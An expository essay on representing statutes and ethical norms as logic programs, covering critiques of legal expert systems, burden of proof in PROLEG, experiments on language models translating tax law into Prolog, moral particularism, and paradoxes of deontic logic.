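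Leith mainly objected that the group had misunderstood what law is. He argued that judges interpret legislation in a social setting, which a program built only from the text leaves out. The sources of law support more than one interpretation, and rules have unwritten exceptions. Leith thought lawyers welcomed legal expert systems because they had been taught Hart's view of law as a body of rules. This is slightly unfair to Hart, who also gave lawyers the idea of open texture. Their main disagreement is over clear cases. On Hart's view, a program can decide them and pass doubtful cases to a person, but Leith thought a case looks clear only because lawyers have already interpreted the rule.

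Leith also objected to the group's logic. The philosopher Susan Haack had discussed how poorly the logician's "if ... then" matches the English words, and Leith complained that logic programmers used it without defending their choice. This objection seems weaker. Leith wrongly treats a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened, as another name for logical implication. And a Horn clause only needs to yield the right conclusion when its conditions hold, even if it doesn't capture everything that "if" can mean in English. The more serious problem, which Allen had raised in 1957, is whether "if" in the statute also means "only if".

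By Leith's own account, Marek Sergot later replied that Leith was wrong on most or all counts. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, answer other critics who had made a similar charge. They say they know of nobody who holds that deducing consequences from a formalized statute is the whole of legal reasoning, and they claim only that it is a valuable component of a larger system. The user learns what follows from the rules and then decides what to do about it. They also concede that for acts less convenient than the nationality act, the method gives only a first approximation to a practical system.

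Routen and Bench-Capon also argue that a statute is a better source than an expert for some questions. Their example is a retirement pension under the Social Security Act 1986 for people who were over pensionable age (65 for men and 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. An expert asked in August 1978 who qualified might well have answered "men over 95 and women over 90". A program built on that answer would have been wrong within a year, because eligibility depends on date of birth, not present age. A program that follows the statute stays correct, and if Parliament changes the pensionable age, the programmer has to alter only one definition.

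Leith's remaining complaint was that hardly anyone used these systems. Mycin, a celebrated program for choosing antibiotics, went unused when its builders moved it to hospital wards, and he thought supposedly working legal systems were little better than checklists. That criticism may have been fair in the 1980s, but it is harder to defend for tax. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, reports that Mlang, a program that runs the French income tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Tax computation is mostly a matter of amounts, thresholds and dates, so this result supports the defenders where their case is strongest and does little to answer Leith's objection about words like "vehicle".

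### Rules, exceptions and the burden of proof

Even a statute with clear terms may scatter its exceptions over many pages. Under section 79(1) of the Housing Act 1985, a tenancy is a "secure tenancy", which gives the tenant extra rights, when the landlord and the tenant each satisfy a condition. Section 79(2) makes this subject to exceptions in a schedule and several other sections, including one for long tenancies. Routen and Bench-Capon point out that a programmer can add "not a long tenancy" to the rule, and then every other exception. The resulting rule is logically correct, but it is very complicated and no longer resembles any passage in the act.

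PROLEG, a legal reasoning system that Ken Satoh and colleagues developed in Japan on top of Prolog, keeps rules and exceptions apart. Its rules use `<=` for "if" and contain no negation, and a separate statement attaches each exception to the conclusion it defeats. Section 79 would look like this:

```
secure_tenancy(T) <=
    landlord_condition(T), tenant_condition(T).
exception(secure_tenancy(T), long_tenancy(T)).
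```

To decide whether a flat is let on a secure tenancy, PROLEG first tries to prove the two conditions. If it succeeds, it tries to prove each exception to the conclusion, and the conclusion stands if it can prove none of them. Exceptions can themselves have exceptions, and *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to translate PROLEG programs that allows for these.

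So far this is the method used in the asparagus and penguin examples, in a tidier notation. PROLEG adds an interpretation taken from the courtroom. Judges often have to decide a case while some facts are still uncertain. The law deals with this through the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproved. Japanese judges learn a systematic theory of which party must prove which facts, and PROLEG follows it. The party who relies on a rule has to prove its conditions, and the opponent has to prove any exception.

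Suppose a tenant claims a secure tenancy and the landlord replies that the tenancy was a long one. The lease has been lost, and neither side can show how long it was for. The tenant proves the two conditions, the landlord fails to prove the exception, and the program concludes that the tenancy is secure without assuming that the lease was short. If the landlord bears the burden of proof, the tenant is entitled to win. The nationality act's rule about abandoned infants works in the same way. Negation as failure states the law accurately in these cases, although it was an unreliable guess in the rule about deception.

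The programmer must still decide whether to write something as a condition of a rule or as an exception to it. If "the tenancy is not long" were a condition, the tenant would have to prove it and would lose without the lease. Both versions give the same answer when all the facts are known, so testing only complete cases will not reveal the difference. Words such as "unless" and "subject to" are a hint about who bears the burden of proof, but courts decide where the statute does not specify it.

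Encoders sometimes add whole norms as well. In *Taking stock of available technologies for compliance checking on first-order knowledge*, Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2022) encoded a four-article licence agreement in six rule languages, including PROLEG. Article 1 grants the licensee a licence to evaluate a product. Their program begins with a general prohibition on evaluating the product and treats the licence as an exception to it. This is a sensible interpretation, since a licence would be pointless if anyone could evaluate the product anyway, but the article itself does not state the prohibition.

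### Programs that leave the question open

If a court has not yet decided whether a toy car is a vehicle, a program can set out the arguments on each side. Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed treating open texture in this way, with rules that support opposite conclusions:

```
vehicle(X) :- has_motor(X).
not_vehicle(X) :- toy(X).
```

The electric toy car satisfies both rules. The program reports both proofs, and the user weighs them, perhaps with the help of decided cases. The programmer no longer has to treat the term as if it had a sharp boundary, but still has to choose which considerations count as arguments.

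Discretion needs a different treatment, because there an official is free to choose and may not have to follow the stronger argument. Joaquín Arias and colleagues built s(LAW), a system for representing vague terms and administrative discretion, and applied it to the award of school places in the Madrid region. It runs on a goal-directed form of answer set programming. Like Prolog, this works backwards from a question, but it can also handle cycles through negation. A simplified rule for a school that may admit a child in special circumstances could be:

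```
admit(C) :- special_case(C), not refuse(C).
refuse(C) :- special_case(C), not admit(C).
```

The program finds one answer in which the school admits the child and another in which it refuses. The justification for each answer shows that the answer depends on the school's choice. If the child has no special circumstances, neither rule applies, and the school has no choice to make under this provision.

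These two rules have the same form as the pair about the nurse's deception, but here the two answers correctly describe the law, which permits either decision and specifies which body makes it. A parent can see from the program whether the school had discretion, but not whether it used that discretion well.

### When several people encode the same act

An Australian experiment in late 2020 tested whether competent people working separately would translate a statute into much the same program, as they would if its text determined the translation. Bae cites the experiment as evidence that encoding involves interpretive choices. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding legislation, translated parts of the Copyright Act 1968 into a rule language with operators for obligation and permission. They had up to seven and a half hours for each of two rounds.

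In the first round, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The organisers then compared the basic terms each coder had defined, such as "the dealing is for the purpose of research". For each pair of coders, the organisers divided the number of shared terms by the average number the two had used. The average overlap was 4.27%, and no two coders had written any rule in common.

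Before the second round, the three met for two hours to agree on key terms, and then separately encoded sections on the nature of copyright and its infringement. The overlap in terms rose to 57.64%, but the overlap in rules only to 1.01%. Much of the remaining difference was superficial. After the organisers had standardised capital letters, tenses and the like, and corrected some faulty rules, the figures were higher:

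| | Shared terms, as written | Shared terms, after cleaning | Shared rules, as written | Shared rules, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| After agreeing on terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The gain from the meeting is uncertain because there were only three participants and the sections differed in each round. The measure also compares the wording of the programs, not their answers. One person may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and the programs will still agree on every case. The low figures therefore do not show that the coders disagreed that much about the law.

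Some differences did concern the law. Section 40 lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders recorded these matters as plain facts and left out the obligation to consider them, so that coder's program could not detect when a decision-maker ignored them. Another coder treated "research or study" as one term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The coders had worked only from the act, not from court decisions.

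Elsewhere the act's wording prevents a complete translation. Section 36 lists matters that a court must take into account when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, but introduces them with the word "include". The list is therefore open, unlike the schedule of exemptions for buying knives, and a program that applied the closed-world assumption to it would misstate the law. The coders marked vague terms with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. They could not ask a court to interpret the terms in advance, because Australia's constitution allows federal courts to decide only matters that involve somebody's actual rights or duties. The authoritative answer comes after a dispute, when the program may already have been in use for years.

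### Language models as translators

Translating statutes by hand is slow, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether large language models can do the translation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses nine sections of the United States tax code and 100 invented cases, where the task is to calculate how much tax somebody owes. An answer counted as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar.

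They compared three methods. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and worked out the tax itself. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, which a standard Prolog system then ran. If the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered. In the third, the model translated only the facts of the case. People had already written the statutes in Prolog, and the model also saw the five most similar cases with their correct translations. The results for three of OpenAI's models were:

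| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates statutes and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Model translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
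| GPT-5 | Model translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Model translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

All three models did best when people had written the rules. This suggests that translating the statutes was the harder part, though the worked examples must also have helped. Newer models may well translate statutes better.

Jurayj and colleagues do not classify the mistakes by type, but their figures separate programs that fail from programs that run and give the wrong amount. Some smaller models produced a working program in only three cases out of 100. These failures are fairly harmless, since the taxpayer knows to ask someone else, whereas a taxpayer given a wrong amount cannot tell that it is wrong. Accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agree catches some of these errors but also rejects some right answers. With o3 translating both statutes and facts, this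 check cut the wrong answers from 15 to 9 and the right ones from 75 to 65. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same amount both directly and with the hand-written rules, it made no mistakes but left 53 cases unanswered.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, suspected that models did well when answering directly partly because they had seen these cases in training. They asked each model to pick out the original wording of a case from close paraphrases. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% after adjusting for guessing. They then changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, the accuracy of GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% to 73%. When GPT-5 translated the facts and Prolog applied hand-written rules, accuracy was 95% both before and after the change.

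Prolog did worse than direct answering on questions without arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5 got 90% of the original questions right directly but only 81% through Prolog, and most other models showed a similar gap. A likely reason is that the model has to describe the facts in exactly the terms that the hand-written rules use, so a reasonable translation can still fail to match them. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), the source of the statutes, cases and rules in both tests, acknowledges that there are other ways to represent them.

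Neither test shows how a model handles open texture, because the dataset's makers had edited the statutes to remove ambiguities. Checks on a program's syntax reveal even less. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested translation into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), 88.8% of the code that GPT-4.1 produced from French tax law in that work was syntactically valid. Such code follows Catala's grammar but can still apply a tax to the wrong person.

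### Checking a program against what officials and firms did

In the tax tests, the correct amounts for the altered cases of Kordjamshidi and colleagues came from running the same hand-written rules that the Prolog method used. If those rules misstate the statute, the answer key contains the same mistake. Bae argues that this problem is general because researchers usually grade a legal program against answers by someone who has read the same law, so the program can score well by matching that person's interpretation.

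Instead, he compared programs with records that did not depend on his own reading. Korean law gives advantages to small and medium-sized firms, and listed companies state in each annual report whether they qualify. He compared 10,901 of these yearly statements with a program based on the statute, its decree and the decree's annexes. These texts set tests that logic programs handle well, such as revenue ceilings for each industry. The program agreed with the companies in 83 to 86% of cases.

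The largest improvement, to between 89 and 90% agreement, came from adding a transitional provision outside the main text. When the government changed the size tests in 2015, it let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. A programmer who carefully translated only the main text would have missed this provision, even though it was available in writing.

The law was less clear about firms that were still too large after that date. They either lost their status at once or received a further three years' grace, depending on how the provision is read. Bae had chosen the stricter reading. In the 189 yearly statements where the two readings gave different results, companies followed his in 130. That is some support, but it shows only how most companies understood the law. A Korean ministry publishes interpretations of such provisions, which officials generally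 follow, but they do not bind the courts. The courts can also disagree with each other. In a tax case, Korea's Supreme Court held that an old transitional provision had survived a complete revision of the act, and the Constitutional Court later ruled that reading unconstitutional.

Disputed readings of a law can have large effects. Bae cites work on Italy's electoral law in which different candidates won seats in parliament depending on which interpretation was applied to the same 2022 votes. Once such a dispute is officially settled, though, a programmer can encode the answer and the program will apply it to every later case.

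Some provisions call for a new judgment each time. German hospitals must expect to carry out a minimum number of certain operations to be entitled to perform them, and health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. A program can compare the number of operations with the minimum, but Bae concludes that it cannot encode the insurers' judgment. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%.

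## Whether ethics can be written down as rules, the debate since 1930

The word "justified" is as vague in the German hospital rules as in the rule about deception, but for the hospital rules a programmer can point to an enacted text and to the insurers who have to apply it. H. L. A. Hart's chapter *Justice and Morality*, from *The Concept of Law* (1961), helps to explain why ethics has no enacted text and no equivalent of the insurers.

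Hart imagines an early society whose only rules are the ones its members accept and press one another to follow. Such a society may not clearly distinguish legal rules from moral ones. The distinction appears when the society adopts rules about its rules. A rule of recognition identifies which laws are valid, for instance those a parliament enacts. Rules of change let someone introduce or repeal a law, and rules of adjudication let someone decide whether a person has broken one.

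When Sadri translated section 1(1) of the nationality act, she did not have to ask whether it belonged to British law, because Parliament had passed it. A programmer who writes a clause justifying deception whenever it spares someone distress has no such enactment to rely on. The programmer could survey a community and encode what most people there accept, but Hart points out that accepted morality can be cruel or superstitious. In one society, he says, a wife may have a duty to throw herself on her husband's funeral pyre, so a program could reproduce that society's morality perfectly and still give terrible advice.

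### Why nobody can amend a moral rule

It makes sense to announce that an act will be a criminal offence from 1 January, but not that it will stop being immoral from tomorrow. Hart compares the second announcement to a story, perhaps invented, about the headmaster of a new school who declared that from the following term it would be a tradition for senior boys to dress in a certain way. The headmaster could not create a tradition by declaring it, because traditions grow and decay and cannot be enacted.

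Statutes can help to change morality. A law that sets a standard of honesty, for example, may gradually lead people to expect more honesty from one another. But while a clear and valid statute certainly changes the law, its effect on morality is always uncertain.

This makes an ethical program hard to maintain. The nationality program needs revising when Parliament amends the act, and the amendment has a date. A statute that everyone considers pointless remains law until someone repeals it, whereas a moral rule, on Hart's account, drops out of a society's morality once nobody there considers it important. A program that still contains the rule is then out of date, although no event has alerted the programmer.

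Hart distinguishes morality from law by four features: moral rules cannot be changed deliberately, they are important, moral offences are voluntary, and moral pressure appeals to conscience more than to fear. Cane (2012), in *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action*, argues that none of the four clearly separates the two. Hart had conceded part of this himself, since traditions cannot be enacted either. A programmer needs only the narrower point that nobody has the authority to define "justified" in ethics.

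Hart's discussion of voluntary offences shows what to keep out of the definition of "justified". Someone who kills by accident, despite taking every care, has an excuse, but the killing is still something to deplore. Someone who has to kill in self-defence has a justification, because the rules allow killing in that situation. A program should keep excuses and justifications apart:

```
wrong(A) :- deceives(A), not justified(A).
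blameworthy(A) :- wrong(A), not excused(A).
```

A nurse who is delirious with fever and misleads a patient has an excuse. If the programmer listed delirium under "justified", the program would classify what she told the patient as acceptable.

### Ross's list of duties

In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) tried to list the kinds of consideration that make an act right or wrong. He argued against two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant had held that certain duties, such as telling the truth, never give way to the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore had held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible.

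Ross argues against Kant that a person may break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. His example against Moore is a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to if kept, but 1,001 units for somebody else if broken. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but most people would want a much larger gain before doing so. A defender of Moore could reply that broken promises also weaken trust. Ross answers that even if we count the loss of trust and raise the gain from breaking the promise until it is slightly larger again, the promise still seems binding.

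He concludes that a promise creates a prima facie duty, a duty that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by another duty. His list, which he did not claim was complete or final, has seven entries:

| Prima facie duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done |
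| Gratitude | Services that others have done for one |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve |
| Beneficence | Other people whose condition one can improve |
| Self-improvement | One's own character or understanding, which one can improve |
| Non-maleficence | The possibility of injuring others |

The nurse who tells a widow that her husband is on his way goes against fidelity and serves beneficence. A program can record both, and for an act with one duty on each side it can also state what would justify the act:

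```
counts_against(A, fidelity) :- lie(A).
counts_for(A, beneficence) :- spares_distress(A).
justified(A) :-
    counts_for(A, D), counts_against(A, E), outweighs(D, E, A).
```

This is some progress, because the program now shows what the nurse has to weigh. But "justified" depends on "outweighs", and Ross thinks no general rules determine how stringent one duty is compared with another. He offers only the rough guidance that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a great deal of weight, and that not injuring people is in general more binding than helping them. This is why people do not think it right to steal from one person to give alms to another. Beyond that, he quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception".

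The last condition of the rule therefore has to mention the particular act, A. Otherwise, the program would need a fixed ranking in which beneficence either always or never outweighs fidelity, and Ross's cases of the trivial appointment and the 1,001 units are evidence against both rankings.

Ross compares judging whether a particular act is right to judging how beautiful a poem is. A reader can list the poem's good and bad qualities, but the list does not logically imply a verdict on the whole. Ross considers the general duties self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics, but he thinks a judgment about a particular act is only a more or less probable opinion. Unless somebody supplies weights for the duties, a logic program can do little with such a theory except print the considerations and leave the verdict to the user. Later researchers wrote programs that learn from examples how to weigh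 duties.

Ross also thinks that an outweighed duty still has some force. A person who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. A program that reports only that breaking the promise was "justified" leaves out what the person should still feel and do.

### McDowell's argument against a code

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) doubts that any set of rules could capture what a good person knows. He argues against the view that this knowledge consists of universal principles, and that a person deduces what to do from a principle and a fact about the situation. Prolog deduces conclusions from rules and stored facts in the same way.

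McDowell finds it quite implausible that an adult's moral outlook could be written down as a set of rules. He thinks that however carefully someone drew up the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck them as wrong, even though they had not changed their mind about anything. He gives little direct argument for this, and mostly tries to rebut one reason for doubting it, which is that if a kind person acts consistently, some rule must be guiding them.

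McDowell's argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this is the same as before. Everything the pupil had written up to 1,000 fitted both the teacher's understanding of the rule and the pupil's. Even if the pupil had said "I'm adding 2 each time", the teacher could not have detected the difference, because those words fit either understanding. According to McDowell, most people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of which things are similar. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, he thinks, moral judgment can depend on it openly and still be rational.

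This seems right, but it does not show that an ethical code is impossible. Adding 2 depends on the same shared sense of similarity, yet a programmer can write that rule in one line. McDowell himself accepts that one can set out the continuation of a number series as a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) raises the related worry that such arguments apply wherever people use concepts or reason at all. Kantians would not be troubled if their central principle were no worse off than the basic rules of logic.

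McDowell also describes virtue as a form of perception. A kind person notices that a friend is in trouble and misses a party to comfort them, without consulting a ranking of friendship and pleasure. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles and wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reply that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if rules govern grammar. Native speakers follow many rules that they could not state, and linguists write some of them down. So "justified" may have a definition even though the programmer cannot state it, and knowledge elicitation may be very difficult here but not hopeless.

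That leaves McDowell's prediction that every draft of the rules will fail somewhere. The programmer's attempts to define "justified" fit this prediction well, since each allowed some deceptions it should have ruled out, but a few failures can't prove that every draft must fail.

McDowell argues that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, because a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings but must also recognise when somebody's rights matter more. A programmer therefore could not finish a set of rules for kindness, test it, and then add a separate set for fairness. Choosing the inputs is also partly a moral task, because a program has only the facts that somebody has decided to enter, and in McDowell's view much of virtue lies in seeing which fact about a situation matters most.

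### Reasons that switch off

Ross thinks that if an act is a lie, that always counts against it, though other considerations may outweigh this. McDowell thinks that some considerations stop counting altogether. When a brave person sees that they must stay, the danger is no longer a reason to leave, not even an outweighed one.

Jonathan Dancy made this idea central to moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. He writes, in a passage quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, that what favours an act in one case may not matter in another, or may even be "a reason on the other side". Dancy calls this holism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. An audience that will appreciate the joke allows the reason to count, and an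 overly sombre mood makes it stronger.

Deception can behave in this way too. A nurse's deception counts against what she does, but a bluff in a card game is part of the fun. A player who hides an ace also deceives the others, and there the deception counts against the act again. A few fixed rules give the right result in all three cases:

```
counts_against(A, honesty) :-
    deceives(A), not excluded(honesty, A).
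excluded(honesty, A) :- card_game(A), not cheating(A).
counts_for(A, fun) :-
    deceives(A), card_game(A), not cheating(A).
```

The program cannot prove that honesty is excluded in the nurse's case, so the deception counts against her act. It can prove this for the bluff, and the last rule then makes the deception a reason in favour of the act. For the hidden ace, the condition about cheating blocks both lower rules, so the deception counts against the act.

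Dancy argues from holism to particularism, but the program is holistic and consists entirely of general rules. McKeever and Ridge make the same point without a program, arguing that reasons may depend on context in a way that still follows a pattern someone can write down. They give Kant's ethics as an example. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the act is consistent with his central moral principle.

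Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle. If a rule held only by accident, its past success would be a poor reason to trust it in an unfamiliar case, though a programmer might be content with it as long as it held in every case the program handled.

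*Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2007) develops a theory of reasons using default logic, a formal system for rules that hold unless something defeats them. Default rules provide the reasons, and one reason can defeat another by being stronger or by undercutting it, so that the other stops counting. The clause for "excluded" is a simple example of undercutting. Horty applies the theory to Dancy's argument and later expanded the theory into a book. Thomason (2012), in a review of the book also titled *Reasons as Defaults*, warned that the logic might still be too new for many philosophers to know it. Sergot and colleagues had used negation as failure for exceptions more than 25 years earlier.

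Horty also lets default rules decide which of two other defaults has priority. This matters for Ross, who denies that there is a fixed ranking of duties. A program can make the ranking depend on the circumstances:

```
outweighs(beneficence, fidelity, A) :-
    prevents_serious_harm(A), not special_case(A).
```

Defeasible rules can therefore express what Ross and Dancy say about reasons, but they do not supply the exceptions. The only entry under "excluded" is for card games, so the program will count deception against a conjuror and against a friend who plans a surprise party. The programmer could not work out from default logic that those entries are missing. The term "special case" does not specify which cases are exceptions, just as "justified" did not.

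Nor does it determine which features should count by default. If anything can be a reason in some context, pain and the colour of a shoelace seem to have the same standing. Some particularists reply that pain is bad by default, so only the cases where it is not bad need explaining. Negation as failure treats exceptions in the same way. In *Turning on default reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or do not help particularists.

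One way to distinguish default reasons from other reasons relies on what is normal. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that appealing to such defaults gives particularism no special support, and that how general a default is depends on how the world happens to be. For example, most deceptions at a poker table may be bluffs, so a default against deception that suits a hospital ward could be a bad one for a casino.

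In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles*, Dancy argues that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right, without principles to tell them what that is. He may be right about people, who can assess a new situation as they meet it. But a logic program has only its clauses, and his view gives the programmer nothing to replace them with.

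### Where the exceptions could come from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some particularists reject only principles that state their conditions in entirely non-moral terms. Many particularists could accept that deception is wrong unless it is justified, because "justified" is a moral term. But a program needs non-moral conditions if it is to reach a verdict from facts that users can enter without first making the moral judgment themselves.

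Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, then, a table could pair a complete description of every possible situation with the correct verdict. Neither side counts such a table as a set of principles, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A programmer could not use it, because filling it in would require already knowing the verdicts.

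McKeever and Ridge argue that a much shorter complete definition of "justified" must exist. A wise person can judge reliably in a wide range of new situations. They think this would be impossible unless only a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, and a finite number of factors determined in a regular way when each one does. Mark Schroeder objects that people acquire other kinds of knowledge without principles, and that McKeever and Ridge assume too much about how far wisdom extends. Other critics add that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that such a definition exists, and the programmer still has to find it.

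Richard Holton suggests the opposite possibility, that each moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all. On his view, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one. This closely resembles the deception rule, which uses negation as failure. But Holton's clause covers all the principles there are, while the program's "not" covers only those that somebody has entered. The two agree only if the program's list is complete, which is impossible if Holton is right.

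Henry Richardson's idea of specifying norms, which he put forward in 1990, is closer to what a programmer does. When norms conflict, one makes a norm more specific by adding details of who, what, when or how, until it gives an answer. The new norm must still be a version of the old one and must fit with the person's other norms. Somebody might specify the norm against deception as a norm against deceiving people about matters that they are able to decide for themselves:

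```
wrong(A) :- deceives_about(A, P, M), able_to_decide(P, M).
```

The specified norm no longer contains the word "justified". The adviser's client could have decided what to do about the losses, so hiding them is wrong, whereas the confused widow has no decision to make about her husband's return. But the rule also wrongly prohibits the surprise party, because the guest of honour can decide whether to have one. Further specification can fix this, but the revisions may never end, and two people may specify the norm differently, each in a way that fits their other norms.

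### Missing, incomplete and disputed texts

People who say that ethics cannot be written down may mean that no authoritative text states its norms, that no finite text could state them adequately, or that people disagree about what the text should say. Any of these claims can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

A spoken language with no written grammar has no authoritative text, yet its speakers largely agree about which sentences are correct, and a finite grammar might describe the correct ones well. Kant and the utilitarians each offered a one-sentence principle, so they do not differ over length. Two people with the sensitivity McDowell describes could agree about every case, although neither could write a code that covered them all.

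The claim that no finite text could suffice applies to law as well as ethics. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture" and cannot settle every case in advance. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, adds that laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" for this reason, leaving courts to decide particular cases. If McDowell is right about ethics, its rules are incomplete in a similar way, but no court has the authority to complete them.

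Disagreement is a different obstacle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one of the main motives for particularism is that philosophers have long searched for true moral principles and none has won wide agreement. This is weak evidence that no true principles exist, since one of the rejected principles could be correct. But this lack of agreement is a serious problem for anyone testing a program. Ross treats the convictions of thoughtful people as the data for testing a moral theory, and such data are of little use where thoughtful people disagree. Hart thinks some differences, such as how much liberty to give up for equality, may be irreconcilable. He considers it a great merit of democracy that people can try one answer and later choose another.

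Suppose the widow's daughter thinks comfort matters most and the hospital chaplain thinks honesty does. Each could write a complete definition of "justified", and both programs would run without error. A longer list of exceptions would not settle which definition the hospital should use. Bench-Capon observes that when machines simply follow rules, the designer chooses those rules.

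## Conflicting obligations, from deontic logic to answer set programming

Even when a single designer chooses all the rules, two of them can require incompatible acts. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way she sees a man drowning in a river. She ought to keep her promise and she ought to rescue him, but she can't do both. Nearly everyone would tell her to rescue him. Getting a computer to reach that conclusion is awkward because the best-known logic of obligation rules out conflicting obligations.

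### Standard deontic logic

Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. Standard deontic logic, the system that grew out of his work, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that "O p" means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if not doing it is not obligatory. The system has three principles of its own, where the arrow means "if ... then":

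```
K:    if O(p → q) and O p, then O q
D:    if O p, then not O(not p)
NEC:  if p is a logical truth, then O p
```

Logicians usually explain O in terms of possible worlds. O p is true in a situation if p holds in all of that situation's ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everyone does everything they ought to do. D then requires every situation to have at least one ideal alternative.

Let M stand for meeting the friend and R for rescuing the man. Since nobody can be in two places at once, we can treat "if R, then not M" as true in every world under consideration. The contradiction takes five lines:

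```
1. O M              the promise
2. O R              the rescue
3. O(R → not M)     she cannot do both
4. O(not M)         from 2 and 3, by K
5. not O(not M)     from 1, by D
```

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction.

Hatschka (2022) explains in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* why giving up D is not enough. Lines 1 and 4 together make it obligatory both to meet the friend and not to meet her. A contradiction implies every statement q, so by NEC and K, O q follows for any q. For example, it follows that the woman ought to push her friend into the river. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, no world contains both M and not M, so there are no ideal alternatives, and any statement is trivially true in all of them.

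A defender of the standard system could reply that obligations never really conflict, because the promise stops being an obligation once the man is drowning. This is plausible in the drowning case but less so in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who felt bound both to join the resistance and to stay with his elderly mother, because neither obligation obviously cancels the other.

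### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that caused trouble without any dilemma:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The third sentence states a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises when another obligation has been violated. The situation is perfectly ordinary, and each sentence seems to add something to the others. A natural translation is:

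```
1. O go
2. O(go → tell)
3. not go → O(not tell)
4. not go
```

By axiom K, the first two lines imply O(tell). The last two imply O(not tell). Axiom D rules out having both, so Jones's behaviour is impossible in this logic, although it is only bad.

In this translation, O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but inside it in line 3. Moving it to the front in line 3 as well gives O(not go → not tell). This removes the contradiction, but the new line 3 already follows from line 1. If Jones goes in every ideal world, any statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is trivially true in those worlds, including "if he doesn't go, he burns down their barn". The program can also no longer use the fact that Jones is staying at home to derive that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. It still derives that he ought to tell them.

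Another option is to put O inside both conditionals, so that line 2 becomes "go → O tell". The program then gives Jones the right advice, but line 2 now follows from line 4, because in classical logic a conditional with a false condition is always true. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn down the barn" follows in the same way, so the program is useless for working out what Jones should do if he changes his mind.

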